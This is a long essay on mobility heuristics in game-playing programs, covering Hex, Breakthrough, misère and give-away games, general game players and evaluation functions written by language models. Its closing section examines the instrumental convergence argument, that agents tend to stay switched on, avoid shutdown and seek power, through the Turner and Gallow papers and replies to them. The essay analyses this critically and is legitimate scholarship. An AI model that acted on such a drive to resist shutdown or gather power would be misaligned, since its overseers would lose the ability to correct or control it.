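In Hex, players take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On an 11-by-11 board, the first stone leaves 120 empty cells wherever it goes. All unfinished positions at the same search depth therefore have the same mobility. Adding mobility to an evaluation function changes all their scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which of them the program prefers, whatever its weight or sign.

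This comes from the rules for placing stones, so changing the goal does not affect it. MINI-Player's mobility strategy did poorly in suicide Connect-4, but move counts barely differ in that game either, so the result is little evidence about reversed goals in general.

### Races, forced captures and narrow attacks

Breakthrough is a race in which the first player to get a pawn to the far row wins. Pawns move one row forward, either straight ahead or diagonally, and capture only diagonally. Away from the edges, an unobstructed pawn has three moves whether it is five rows from winning or one, so the number of moves doesn't show who is ahead.

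Maximizing the number of legal moves loses the game in this position. White has pawns on f6, b1 and b2, Black has one pawn on h3, and it is White's turn. White can win by moving the f-pawn to f7 and then to the last row, since Black also needs two moves and White goes first. After f7, White would have eight legal moves. But moving the b2 pawn to b3 unblocks the pawn on b1 and gives White nine. A program that searches two moves ahead and counts its own moves will therefore move the pawn to b3. Black then moves to h2, White cannot stop the pawn, and Black wins on its next turn.

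Some evidence from Breakthrough suggests that speed matters more than mobility. Cohen-Solal tested two training targets that favoured quick wins, and the better one did much better in Breakthrough than mobility. Clune's program left mobility out of its evaluation of Chinese checkers, another race game.

Compulsory captures also mislead mobility heuristics. In checkers, players must capture if they can, so offering a piece may cut the opponent's legal moves from eight to one. Inverse mobility counts this as a success, which is why Cluneplayer gave its pieces away in the 2006 final. Under ordinary mobility, a player with a good capture available may be scored as nearly trapped, because the capture may be the only legal move.

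An attack can also win through a single line of play that gives up a lot of mobility on the way. In a well-known chess pattern, Black's king is on h8, hemmed in by its own pawns on g7 and h7, and White's knight is on h6. White moves its queen to g8, where the knight protects it. Black's only legal reply is to take the queen with the rook from f8, and White's knight then gives checkmate from f7. A program that counts its own moves and stops searching after Black's capture would score this line poorly, because White has lost its most mobile piece. Inverse mobility would be a better guide here, because it favours moves that leave the opponent few replies. This case rests on argument alone, as none of the trials grouped positions by how narrow the winning line was.

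### Misère and giveaway games

When the goal is reversed, reversing the sign of mobility works for private cells but not in general.

Having few moves is very different from having none. Milley and Renault (2016), in *Restricted developments in partizan misère game theory*, describe a "hand-tying principle". In normal play, adding an option to a position never hurts a player who plays well, because the player can ignore it. The same is true in misère play unless the player had no options before, in which case gaining one can lose the game. The principle assumes that nothing else about the position changes, whereas a mobility heuristic compares positions that may differ in many ways.

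Milley and Renault also show that a single spare move can lose or win a misère game. To restate their example with cells, suppose that Left moves first, Right has no private cells, and a player who cannot move wins.

- If there are no cells at all, Left cannot move and wins.
- If Left has one private cell, it must fill it. Right then cannot move and wins.
- If there is only a shared cell, which either player may fill, Left must fill it and Right wins.
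- If there is one shared cell and Left also has a private one, Left fills the private cell. Right must then fill the shared one, and Left wins.

In misère play, the private cell loses the game for Left when it is the only cell and wins it when there is also a shared one, so neither a positive nor a negative weight on mobility is right in both cases. With both cells on the board, Left must fill the private one first in misère play, but in normal play it must take the shared one and save the private one for later.

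Good strategies for normal play can fail under the reversed goal. *An Investigation of Partizan Misere Games* (2010) gives the example of a game with two parts, where each player's moves in one part are the opponent's moves in the other. The second player can answer every move by copying it in the other part, and so always makes the last move, which wins in normal play but loses in misère play.

Give-away checkers has the same moves as ordinary checkers, but a player wins by losing every piece or having no legal move. Mańdziuk, Kusiak and Walȩdzik (2007), in *Evolutionary-based heuristic generators for checkers and give-away checkers*, report that trying to lose pieces as fast as possible works badly, because a single remaining piece can barely move and has little choice about where it goes. They show a position in which White has only one piece left and still loses. White has two possible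 first moves, and after one of them Black wins by forcing that piece to capture Black's last four pieces over the next three turns.

Focus, which rewards a player for having few moves, would have rated that lone white piece highly. *Losing at Checkers is Hard* (2018) says that a player in such a game has to lose and also prevent the opponent from losing. A player with several pieces has more ways to do both. When Mańdziuk and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to set the weights in their evaluation functions, the weights for a player's own pieces did not mirror those for the opponent's. They suspect that getting rid of pieces conflicts with staying mobile.

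Reversing the goal of a race can even make spare moves more valuable. In misère Breakthrough, the first player to reach the far row loses. Every move takes a pawn closer to that row, so a player who runs out of safe moves must make the losing one. A pawn *k* steps from the far row has *k* − 1 safe moves if no enemy pawn gets in its way. The player with more safe moves can wait longer, much as in the normal version of private cells. Reversing the sign of mobility because the game is labelled "misère" would therefore be a mistake.

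### What programs have shown in reversed games

In *Playout Policy Adaptation for Games*, Cazenave tested a general method for improving playouts on several games and their misère versions. After each playout, the program makes the winner's moves more likely in later playouts and the alternatives less likely. The table shows how often this program beat a UCT program with random playouts. Each result comes from 500 games on an eight-by-eight board, with 10,000 playouts per move.

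| Game | Wins with the ordinary goal (%) | Wins with the misère goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 54.4 | 97.8 |
| Knightthrough | 64.6 | 100.0 |
| Domineering | 58.0 | 83.4 |
| Nogo | 46.4 | 89.4 |

Knightthrough is Breakthrough with knights that can only move forward. Nogo is a form of Go in which players may not capture or make suicidal moves, and a player with no legal move loses.

The learning method helped much more under the misère goals. Cazenave suggests that this is because misère games are "waiting games" in which many moves lose, so playouts become much more informative once the program learns to avoid those moves. Waiting also makes the games longer and harder to solve. In *Monte Carlo Game Solver* (Cazenave, 2020), a program solved Knightthrough on a five-by-five board in seconds, but needed almost 12 hours and about 20 billion moves to solve the misère version.

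These tests did not use a mobility heuristic. They show that a program can adapt to a reversed goal by learning from payoffs, but not that it would play well by preferring fewer moves. The 13 Ludii games in which negatively weighted mobility came first may provide more direct evidence, but Stephenson and colleagues do not name those games.

### Searching deeper

Some of mobility's failures happen only because programs do not look far enough ahead. A three-move search finds the winning run in the Breakthrough position and the checkmate after the queen sacrifice. But the search has to reach the end of the game, or at least a position where the advantage shows up in the count of available moves. In Breakthrough, a player on turn whose pawn is *k* steps from the far row has to search 2*k* − 1 moves to see it arrive, which is three moves for a pawn two steps away and nine for a pawn five steps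 away.

In Hex on an 11-by-11 board, the shortest possible win takes 21 moves, counting both players' stones, and there are more than 10⁴² ways to play the first 21 moves. Until a search reaches a finished game, mobility doesn't help it choose between moves.

Searching deeper also does not correct the wrong sign. If Left has 30 private cells, Right has 20 and Left moves first, the game lasts 41 moves. After 20 moves, Left still has ten more cells than Right, so a program that searches that far and rewards mobility will score the position as an advantage for Left, even in misère play, where Left is certain to lose.

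Forced captures are a partial exception. Searching one move deeper may show that the opponent takes the offered piece, but the program can then make the same mistake with another piece at its new search limit. Chess programs deal with this by searching until no important captures remain. A general program could do the same, but it would have to work out from the rules which moves are captures.

Mańdziuk and colleagues tested how far search can replace a good evaluation function in give-away checkers. They matched 15 evaluation functions, whose weights had evolved through play, against a program that scored every unfinished position as a draw. Programs using the evolved functions searched six moves ahead, while their opponent searched ten. Twelve of the 15 still scored between 55% and 77.5%, one drew its match and two lost. Each match had only 20 games, so the individual scores are uncertain,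 but the overall pattern is fairly clear. The evolved functions combined many features, such as the number of pieces and how many of them could move, so the result supports using a suitable evaluation function but doesn't isolate the effect of mobility.

### Counting only the useful moves

Another reply is that programs count the wrong moves, but the right thing to count also depends on the game. In late Amazons, counting the empty squares in each player's region fixes the mistake about the corridor and the room, because it estimates the number of turns left. In misère Breakthrough, a pawn next to the far row may have three legal moves, all of which lose, so counting safe steps is much better than counting legal moves.

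Nogo shows how much this can depend on the wording of the rules. Cazenave also describes it as the misère version of Atarigo, a form of Go in which the first player to capture wins. The count of legal moves includes captures if the rules allow them but make the capturing player lose, and excludes them if the rules forbid them. Discarding every move that loses immediately would give nearly the same count in both versions, but the program would have to check the goal to do this.

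A test in Domineering suggests that information about safe moves can be useful under opposite goals. In *Playout Policy Adaptation with Move Features*, Cazenave (2016) let a learning program distinguish moves by whether the cells next to the domino were empty or occupied, which helps it recognise spaces that the opponent cannot use. Its best score against UCT rose from 74.2% to 80.4% in Domineering and from 82.2% to 93.0% in the misère version. The same information did not help a different learning method, whose best score fell from 58.2% to 52.4% in Domineering and from 93.8% to 92.4% in the misère version. The first program did not assume that safe moves were good, but adjusted its preferences according to who won each playout.

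A better count of available moves does not help in every game. In a race, the number of safe moves does not show how far each player has to go. In Hex, a program could count the cells that might still form part of a winning connection, but that measures progress towards the goal, not mobility. In the private-cells game, Right can never interfere with Left's moves, so the count is already exact. But a program that preferred more of these moves would still keep its third cell in misère play and lose.

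## Choosing the sign and weight for each game

The program that keeps its third cell in misère play loses because its programmer fixed the sign of the mobility weight before seeing the goal. A program could instead choose the sign after it receives the rules, but it would have to determine within minutes, without human help, whether a positive or negative weight suits the goal.

### Trying both directions at once

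*Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player* (Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone, 2006) describes a program that tries both signs for every feature it finds in the rules, creating one heuristic that rewards high values and another that rewards low ones.

The competition organisers scrambled the names in GDL descriptions to prevent players from using them as clues, so the program looks for patterns instead. It can recognise that a list such as "1 2, 2 3, 3 4" puts objects in order, even if the list reads "q w, w e, e r". It uses these orderings to find step counters and to number the rows and columns of a board.

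The program first assumes that any fact with three parts, such as *cell(a, 4, bk)*, describes a board, then checks this by playing random moves. In a small chess endgame, the blank symbol appears in many cells at once, so it cannot be a single piece, while the black king only ever appears in one cell. During the competition, the program spent the first 10% of its start clock on these checks.

It then creates features of three kinds:

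- the row and column of each piece, and the distances between pieces;
- the number of markers of each type, where a marker is something like an Othello disc that can occupy many cells;
- the amount of any quantity, such as money.

The program's features do not include the number of legal moves, so it never tests whether mobility helps, although it could have treated a move count like any other feature.

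To turn a feature into a heuristic, the program rescales it to a value *V* between 0 and 1. If *R*⁻ and *R*⁺ are the lowest and highest payoffs in the game, the two heuristics are

- maximize: *H* = 1 + *R*⁻ + (*R*⁺ − *R*⁻ − 2) · *V*
- minimize: *H* = 1 + *R*⁻ + (*R*⁺ − *R*⁻ − 2) · (1 − *V*)

With payoffs from 0 to 100, both scores run from 1 to 99, so a certain win always scores higher than an unfinished game and a certain loss scores lower. The two scores for a position add up to 100, as mobility and focus do.

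At the 2005 competition, the program had about two dozen heuristics for a typical game and almost 200 processes running in parallel. On each turn, the main process sent the current position to the others and gave each a heuristic to search with. Several processes often had the same heuristic, but they broke ties at random and so explored different lines. A few searched without any heuristic, looking only for the end of the game.

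Each process sent back its best move. If a search without a heuristic had solved the position, the main process played that search's move. Otherwise it gave priority to moves from deeper searches.

Search depth is a poor basis for choosing a sign. One search may get deeper than another because alpha-beta can skip more branches, which is not evidence that its heuristic suits the goal. Kuhlmann and colleagues acknowledge that finding a principled way to choose between the suggested moves, perhaps by using the goal, was still an open problem.

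In the slides for their conference talk, Kuhlmann and colleagues report a better method. The program holds an internal tournament between its heuristics during the start clock and uses the winner in the match, so the payoffs determine the sign. The program finished third in the 2006 competition, about three games behind the leader after 72 matches.

### What the tests of both directions showed

Kuhlmann and colleagues tested three of the generated heuristics against opponents that searched without a heuristic. Each player had 60 seconds to prepare and 60 seconds for each move. The last column gives an estimate of how often a player would win if everyone moved at random.

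| Game | Heuristic | Wins | Wins by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothello | Have few markers | 15 of 15 | Just under 50% |
| Hallway | Move one's pawn forward | 15 of 15 | About 20% |
| Farmers | Have a lot of money | 11 of 25 | 35% |

Nothello is Othello with the goal reversed, Hallway is a race in which players can place walls, and Farmers is a trading game for three players. The results in Nothello and Hallway are far too good to be luck. In Farmers, the program would have needed 14 wins to rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

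But Kuhlmann and colleagues chose the heuristic for each game themselves, using what they knew about that game. The tests show that the program's list contained a good heuristic for at least two of the games, though not that the program could have found it.

Nor is the sign always as obvious as it looks in Nothello. UC Irvine's *Tuning the evaluation function* (1997), a set of lecture notes, suggests trying this formula for ordinary Othello, where the player with more discs wins:

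*E* = −1 × (lead in discs) + 10 × (lead in corners) + 1 × (own legal moves)

Discs have a negative weight, even though the goal is to have more of them. A player with nine moves and as many corners as the opponent scores 15 when six discs behind, but only 3 when six discs ahead. A program that copied the sign from the goal would therefore use the wrong sign for discs during most of the game.

### Estimating weights from sample games

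The Othello formula is a weighted sum of features. Stanford's general game playing course teaches the same approach, with heuristics such as mobility, focus and goal proximity as the features. Nobody can know the right weights before seeing the game, but the course suggests that a program might estimate them by playing a few games against itself during the start clock.

A program can choose the weights, including their signs, by fitting them to actual payoffs with least squares regression. Suppose it plays six random games. Midway through each, it records its lead in pieces, *p*, and its lead in legal moves, *m*, counting each player's moves on that player's latest turn.

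| Game | Lead in pieces (*p*) | Lead in moves (*m*) | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 50 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

If mobility is the only feature, the best fit is *E* = 50 + 12.5*m*, so more moves look like an advantage. With both features, the best fit is

*E* = 50 + 50*p* − 25*m*

which matches all six payoffs exactly. Mobility now has a negative weight. Games 2 and 3 show why: the program was one piece ahead in both, but it won the game in which it had no lead in moves and only drew the other. Games 4 and 5 follow the same pattern. Mobility looked good by itself only because the program usually had more moves when it had more pieces.

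The sign of a mobility weight can therefore depend on both the goal and the other features in the formula. According to course slides from the University of Basel, a weighted sum relies on the assumption that each feature contributes independently, which is usually wrong but acceptable. Regression can account for correlated features, as it does here, but not for a feature whose effect changes with the position. For example, no single mobility weight would be right if extra moves helped a player who was behind and hurt one who was ahead.

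Fitting to payoffs also makes the weights depend on the goal. If the wins and losses in the table were swapped, both signs would reverse and the formula would become *E* = 50 − 50*p* + 25*m*. Clune's control term would stay the same because it was fitted to move counts.

Six games are far too few to choose the sign reliably. If mobility made no difference and there were no draws, the side with more moves would still win at least five of the six games, or at most one, 22% of the time. If the side with more moves instead wins 55% of random games, a program that played 25 of them and went with the majority would choose the wrong sign about 31% of the time. With 400 games, it would do so about 2% of the time, but a slow GDL reasoner may not get through that many before the match starts. Recording more positions from each game helps less than it seems to, because all the positions in a game share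 one result.

Random games are also a biased sample, since they show what wins against random opponents. Getting rid of pieces quickly may well win random games of give-away checkers, but it works badly against a good player. MINI-Player partly avoids this problem by switching strategies according to their results in guided playouts.

### Predicting the best heuristic from the rules

A program might need fewer sample games if it had data on what had worked in similar games. In the second part of their 2021 study, Stephenson and colleagues tested this idea with the win rates they had measured in 695 Ludii games.

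They described each game by the ludemes in its rules, out of 547 in the language at the time. For each heuristic, they trained a model to predict its win rate from those ludemes. Given a new game, the program would use the heuristic with the highest predicted win rate. Since the heuristics included positive and negative versions, this would choose both the feature and its sign.

Stephenson and colleagues tried ten learning methods, and the best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts games by a series of questions, such as whether the rules include dice or captures, and predicts a win rate from the training games that gave the same answers. They trained on all the games but one, predicted the win rates for the missing game, and repeated this for every game.

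They compared the methods by regret, the win rate a program loses by not using the best heuristic for the game. Suppose material wins 50% of its matches in some game, mobility 65% and line completion 80%. A program that chooses mobility has a regret of 15 percentage points, and one that chooses material has 30. The average regret over all games measures the win rate lost by not knowing which heuristic is best in each.

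| Way of choosing | Average win rate (%) | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always mobility | 57.75 | 20.96 |
| Always material, the best on average | 62.09 | 16.62 |
| Random forest | 71.03 | 7.68 |
| Best heuristic in each game | 78.71 | 0 |

The paper gives the figures for material and the random forest, and the others can be calculated from its results. Reading the rules recovered just over half of what a program loses by always using material. It also gained about 13 points over always using mobility, which gained only about nine over having no preference. In these games, knowing something about the game helped more than a general preference for more moves.

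The regret figures are probably slightly too high because the best measured win rate in each game includes some luck. This affects every row in the same way, so it does not explain the random forest's lead.

Related games are a bigger concern, because when Stephenson and colleagues left out one kind of draughts, the model could still learn from the others. A much simpler method, which averages the results of the most similar games, reached 70.46%, almost as high as the random forest. Much of the gain may therefore come from recognising which family a game belongs to. For example, the library includes 88 sowing games of the mancala type, which form a clear cluster when sorted by their ludemes. A game with no relatives in the library would be harder to predict, and leaving out whole families at a time would show by how much.

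The model may also miss a reversed goal, because its input lists the ludemes in a game's rules but not how they fit together. If two games use the same ludemes but give the win to opposite players, the model makes the same prediction for both.

Stephenson and colleagues do not report how often the model chose mobility, with either sign. They suggest that a weighted combination of heuristics usually plays better than any single one, and that material and mobility combine well in many games. But finding good weights for hundreds of games would take a lot of computation, and they left it for later work.

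### Evaluation functions written by language models

A language model can read how a game is won and write an evaluation function for it, choosing the features and signs that seem suitable. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on ten games, including four they invented so that the model could not have seen them before.

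Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in ordinary language and records of five games, and wrote a Python program that could list the legal moves, apply a move and score a finished game. Automatic tests compared the program with the recorded games, and the model corrected the program's mistakes. Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move.

Lehrach and colleagues also asked the model for evaluation functions. They gave it the rules and the code and asked for an informative estimate of a player's chances, without mentioning mobility. There is no correct answer to test an evaluation function against, so they had the model write several and chose the best by tournament. The tournament also included a version with no evaluation function, which scored each new position by playing ten random games from it. Kuhlmann and colleagues used much the same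 method in 2006, but their candidates came from fixed templates.

The evaluation functions helped in only two of the ten games, a larger form of tic-tac-toe and a negotiation game called Bargaining. In the other eight, Lehrach and colleagues saw no improvement or harm. One of those eight was an invented form of chess, where one might expect mobility to help.

The paper prints two evaluation functions, both for Bargaining, and neither counts moves. In Bargaining, two players divide a set of items that they value differently. One function first assumes that a player will get half the total value, so if the items are worth 10 to the player, the starting score is 5. When the opponent makes an offer, the score on the player's turn is the higher of 5 and the offer's value to the player.

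Counting moves could not have helped in Bargaining. A player can propose any division of the items or accept the last offer, so the number of legal moves is constant after the first offer. It is 19 when there is one item of one kind and two each of two others. Counting moves also could not have helped in the larger tic-tac-toe if players fill one cell per turn, as in the ordinary game, because the number of legal moves then depends only on how many turns have been played. The results from these two games, where evaluation functions helped, therefore don't show whether mobility is useful in other games.

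The complete system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of the ten games, but this is not evidence for the evaluation functions either. In the invented chess, Gemini lost all 200 games, 189 of them by forfeit, and most or all of those forfeits occurred because it failed to give a legal move.

Some later work omits evaluation functions. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) defines a game program with functions for legal moves and final payoffs but none for scoring unfinished positions. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that in Connect Four, tree search using rules written by a language model beat that same model playing directly by 29 games to 1. Adding a count of legal moves to such programs would take one more line of code.

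*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for written heuristics. Search with heuristics evolved alongside the rest of the program beat search with a trained neural network in 91.2% to 99.7% of games, depending on the number of simulations. Against a dedicated game engine, the heuristic version scored at most 3.6%. The paper credits that small success to a heuristic for "open-line threat evaluation", which, judging by its name, looks for threats to complete a line rather than for more available moves.

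Nobody appears to have measured what a mobility term adds to an evaluation function written by a language model. A simple test would be to ask a model to write functions for the ordinary and misère versions of games such as Domineering and Breakthrough. If the model included mobility, one could check whether it changed the term's sign between versions, then play each function with that sign reversed to see whether the original choice was correct.

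## What the results say about the claim that most goals favour options

A programmer who builds in a preference for more moves assumes that options help under most goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar but much broader claim about intelligent agents in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. The claim, usually called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have a use for the same means, such as staying in existence, gathering resources and keeping options open. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π and one that wants to make paperclips can both do more if they stay switched on.

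Bostrom holds that such means are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims. Something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing, because the drawbacks of pursuing it can outweigh the benefit. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. Likewise, in the Breakthrough position described earlier, White has more legal moves after pushing its b-pawn, but loses the race because it spends a turn on the push.

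### Choosing among random outcomes

The simplest argument for options uses basic probability. Suppose a player will choose one of *n* outcomes and will know their values when it chooses. Each value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

The best of the *n* values is below *x* only if all of them are, which has probability *x*ⁿ. The average of the best value is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − *x*ⁿ) d*x* = 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1)

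If an opponent makes the choice and picks the worst outcome for the player, the same reasoning gives 1/(*n* + 1).

| Number of outcomes | Player chooses | Opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The first few options matter most. Going from one outcome to two adds 0.17, while going from 30 to 31 adds only 0.001.

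Reversing the goal, so that a value *v* becomes 1 − *v*, changes neither column, because the reversed values are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. A player choosing between outcomes worth 0.2 and 0.7 takes the second. After reversal, the outcomes are worth 0.8 and 0.3, so the player takes the first.

The fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) is also the share of goals that favour a move leading to a choice of *n* outcomes over a move leading to a single different one. If one move leads to one outcome and another leads to a choice of four different ones, each of the five is equally likely to be the best. The second move is therefore better under 80% of goals and worse under 20%. With two outcomes against four, a third of goals favour the smaller set.

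All this depends on being able to choose well. A player that picks at random averages 0.5 however many outcomes it has.

### What happens when both sides have choices

In *The effect of mobility on minimaxing of game trees*, Levene and Fenner (2001) studied the two-player version. They wanted to explain a result by Beal and Smith, who had a chess program score unfinished positions with random numbers. The program played better the further ahead it searched, even though its scores contained no information about chess.

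When a program searches two moves ahead and scores the resulting positions at random, each of White's moves is worth the lowest score among Black's replies. The lowest of three random numbers is usually higher than the lowest of thirty, so the program tends to choose moves that leave Black few replies, as a program using inverse mobility would. Levene and Fenner prove a more general result for simplified game trees, in which the number of moves at each depth depends only on White's first move. The search is at least as likely to choose first move A as first move B if A never gives Black more choices later than B does, and never gives White fewer.

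Levene and Fenner's theorem shows which moves a search with random scores will prefer, but not that those moves win. To conclude that the moves are also good, they need a separate "mobility assumption", that restricting the opponent and keeping one's own choices is better in the game being played. They consider this assumption reasonable for chess and Othello.

If the random numbers are the true values of finished games, though, the preferred moves are better on average. Suppose Black has two replies and White then has two answers to each. With random values between 0 and 1, White's expected value is 0.53. Giving White a third answer to each reply raises it to 0.64. If Black gets a third reply instead, it falls from 0.53 to 0.46.

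The effect is much larger in longer games. Suppose each final position is equally likely to be a win or a loss for White, and White has three moves on every turn while Black has two. If Black moves once and White answers, White can force a win 77% of the time. After three rounds the figure is over 99.9%. If Black has three moves and White has two, White's chance is 42% after one round and about 1% after four. Swapping every win and loss would not change these figures, so the player with more moves should nearly always win long games, whatever the goal.

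Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025), in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*, say this kind of near-certainty arises because such models draw the value of each final position independently. In real games, however, positions that follow from similar play often have similar values. A chess player who is a queen down is losing in most of the positions that can follow, so having many of them to choose from helps little.

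### Why misère games still reverse the heuristic

The independence assumption fails completely in the private-cells game. A legal move need not make a new outcome possible, and Left's three legal moves at the start all lead to the same result, so they are worth no more than one.

In the random model, the number of outcomes a player can choose from gives no information about the value of any one of them. In private cells, however, the number of moves determines who wins, so reversing the goal reverses the value of an extra cell. If the two goals are equally likely, a player wins half the time whether they keep the third cell or give it up.

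Left does have a useful option: the choice between keeping the cell and giving it up. Under each goal, one of these choices wins, so a player who can choose after learning the goal always wins. The convergence claim is about choices like this one, but a program that counts legal moves treats the cell itself as the option.

### The formal version of the claim

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced independent random values with a more general argument from symmetry. The paper's agent moves among a finite number of states. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects on every visit, multiplied by a discount factor *γ* for each step of delay. An optimal policy chooses actions that maximise the total discounted reward.

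They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V**(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s*, because the agent is already there. It then averages over a range of reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into something like a reward per step. With independent uniform rewards, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can settle either in that state or in one neighbouring state, the power is 2/3, as in the simple derivation.

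The main theorems do not require uniform rewards. Suppose an agent can shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in either of two places, and the three final states have rewards of 5, 2 and 1 in some order. Of the six possible assignments, shutting down is best in the two that give it the 5, and entering the room is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for any starting set of rewards. If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the possibilities after one include a relabelled copy of the possibilities after the other, then at least as many assignments favour the first action as the second.

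This is what "most" means in their theorem. The theorem guarantees only that at least as many assignments of rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, which allows a tie. It also gives every assignment the same weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be much more likely than others in practice.

One of their examples keeps Pac-Man's maze and ghosts but discards its score. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in one final state forever, while a surviving player can reach thousands of different patterns of play and continue any of them indefinitely. Under most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will therefore avoid being caught. The argument depends on how many long-run outcomes the agent can reach, not on how many directions Pac-Man can turn at the next junction.

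An action that leads to a state with more power can also be optimal for only a minority of goals. In another example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and a second to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3 because it is a detour for most reward functions. Power is an average over goals, so it does not show for how many of them an action is best, just as mobility's average win rate does not show in how many games it helped.

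The theorems also assume that the agent plays optimally, can see the state it is in, and faces no opponent with its own goal. Pac-Man meets the last condition because its ghosts follow the same rules whatever the player wants. In a two-player game, reversing the payoffs changes what the opponent tries to do, so the environment changes along with the goal and the proof does not directly apply.

### Objections and replies

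In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what an agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy them, and that how much the agent wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants the others.

In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, so this case doesn't support convergence. But Gallow does find a preference for keeping choices open when decisions come in sequence. In his example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it and end the game or wait. A rational agent that cares only about which prize it gets will take the first only if it wants that prize more than every later one. With ten prizes, that happens one time in ten.

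Gallow doubts that this amounts to seeking power or survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. All else being equal, an agent with random desires will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. He also points out that larger sets of options take longer to consider, and that a choice can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely.

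In a discussion of an earlier draft, a reader objected that most random desires would surely make control over the future valuable. Gallow replied that an act that keeps more choices open is part of more possible plans, which counts in its favour. But such an act also tends to make the results less predictable, and random desires somewhat favour acts that leave less to chance. He did not know which effect would be larger in the case they were discussing. He suggested that anyone who disagreed should question his probability distribution over desires. Choosing that distribution is the same problem as choosing a goal distribution for games.

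Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He also uses random goals, but allows any distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no goal in advance. He concludes that power is a convergent goal, but that this may not help much with prediction, because one often cannot tell which of two options gives more power without knowing the goal.

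The same difficulty arises in games whenever a move gives both players more choices. Suppose Black replies, White answers, and the game ends. In one position each player has two moves, and in the other each has three. If half of the final positions are wins for White, White can force a win 56% of the time in the two-move position and 67% in the three-move position. If only a fifth are wins, the two-move position is slightly better for White, at 13% against 12%. The move counts are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine which position is better.

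Tarsney expects convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The equivalent in a game would be a player who could steer play to any final position, and could therefore win under any goal that allowed a win. Having a few more moves than the opponent gives a player far less control than this.

Thorstad takes his objections further by replacing the single shutdown state in the shutdown example with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent might do nothing but count sheep. Once inside, the agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

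Anyone who argues from the number of options must decide which options count as different, and that depends partly on what the agent cares about. Mobility has this problem because the number of legal moves depends on how somebody wrote the rules.

Thorstad also questions whether we can learn much about an agent by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with these two values swapped is possible, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

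Other objections concern different steps in the argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, contends that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. This question largely doesn't arise in games, because their payoffs define success. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, note that an agent, like most states, can want power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Games offer no evidence on this, because a player cannot change what counts as winning.

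### What games would have to be like to test the claim

Ludii's games have many goals, but people invented those goals for play. A playable game usually gives both sides a chance, lasts a reasonable time and rewards skill. Most possible goals would produce games that do none of this. Tic-tac-toe can end in 958 different boards, so there are 2⁹⁵⁸ ways to label each board a win or a loss for the first player, and nearly all of these labellings would look random. Designers also tend to choose goals that depend on how pieces move, such as capturing, blocking or surrounding. That may make mobility more useful in their games than it would be under an arbitrary goal. In misère games, the same connection can make mobility harmful.

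Another difficulty is that one player's gain is usually the other's loss. A program can benefit from having options, from taking them away from its opponent, or both, and its win rate does not separate these effects. If everyone played by mobility, the average result would still be even. The formal theorem concerns one agent's own options, and Gallow points out that there is no general reason to think one agent's power must come at another's expense.

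Single-player puzzles avoid this problem, and MINI-Player's developers found mobility ineffective there, but this is weak evidence against the convergence claim. In the 8-puzzle, the heuristic prefers the blank in the centre to the blank in a corner, but the player can always undo a move. Turner and colleagues prove that two states have almost the same power if each can reach the other in one step and the agent is patient. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Since the centre is two steps from a corner, their powers differ by at most 0.02. The convergence claim therefore gives no reason to prefer the centre, and the heuristic fails there because it counts current moves.

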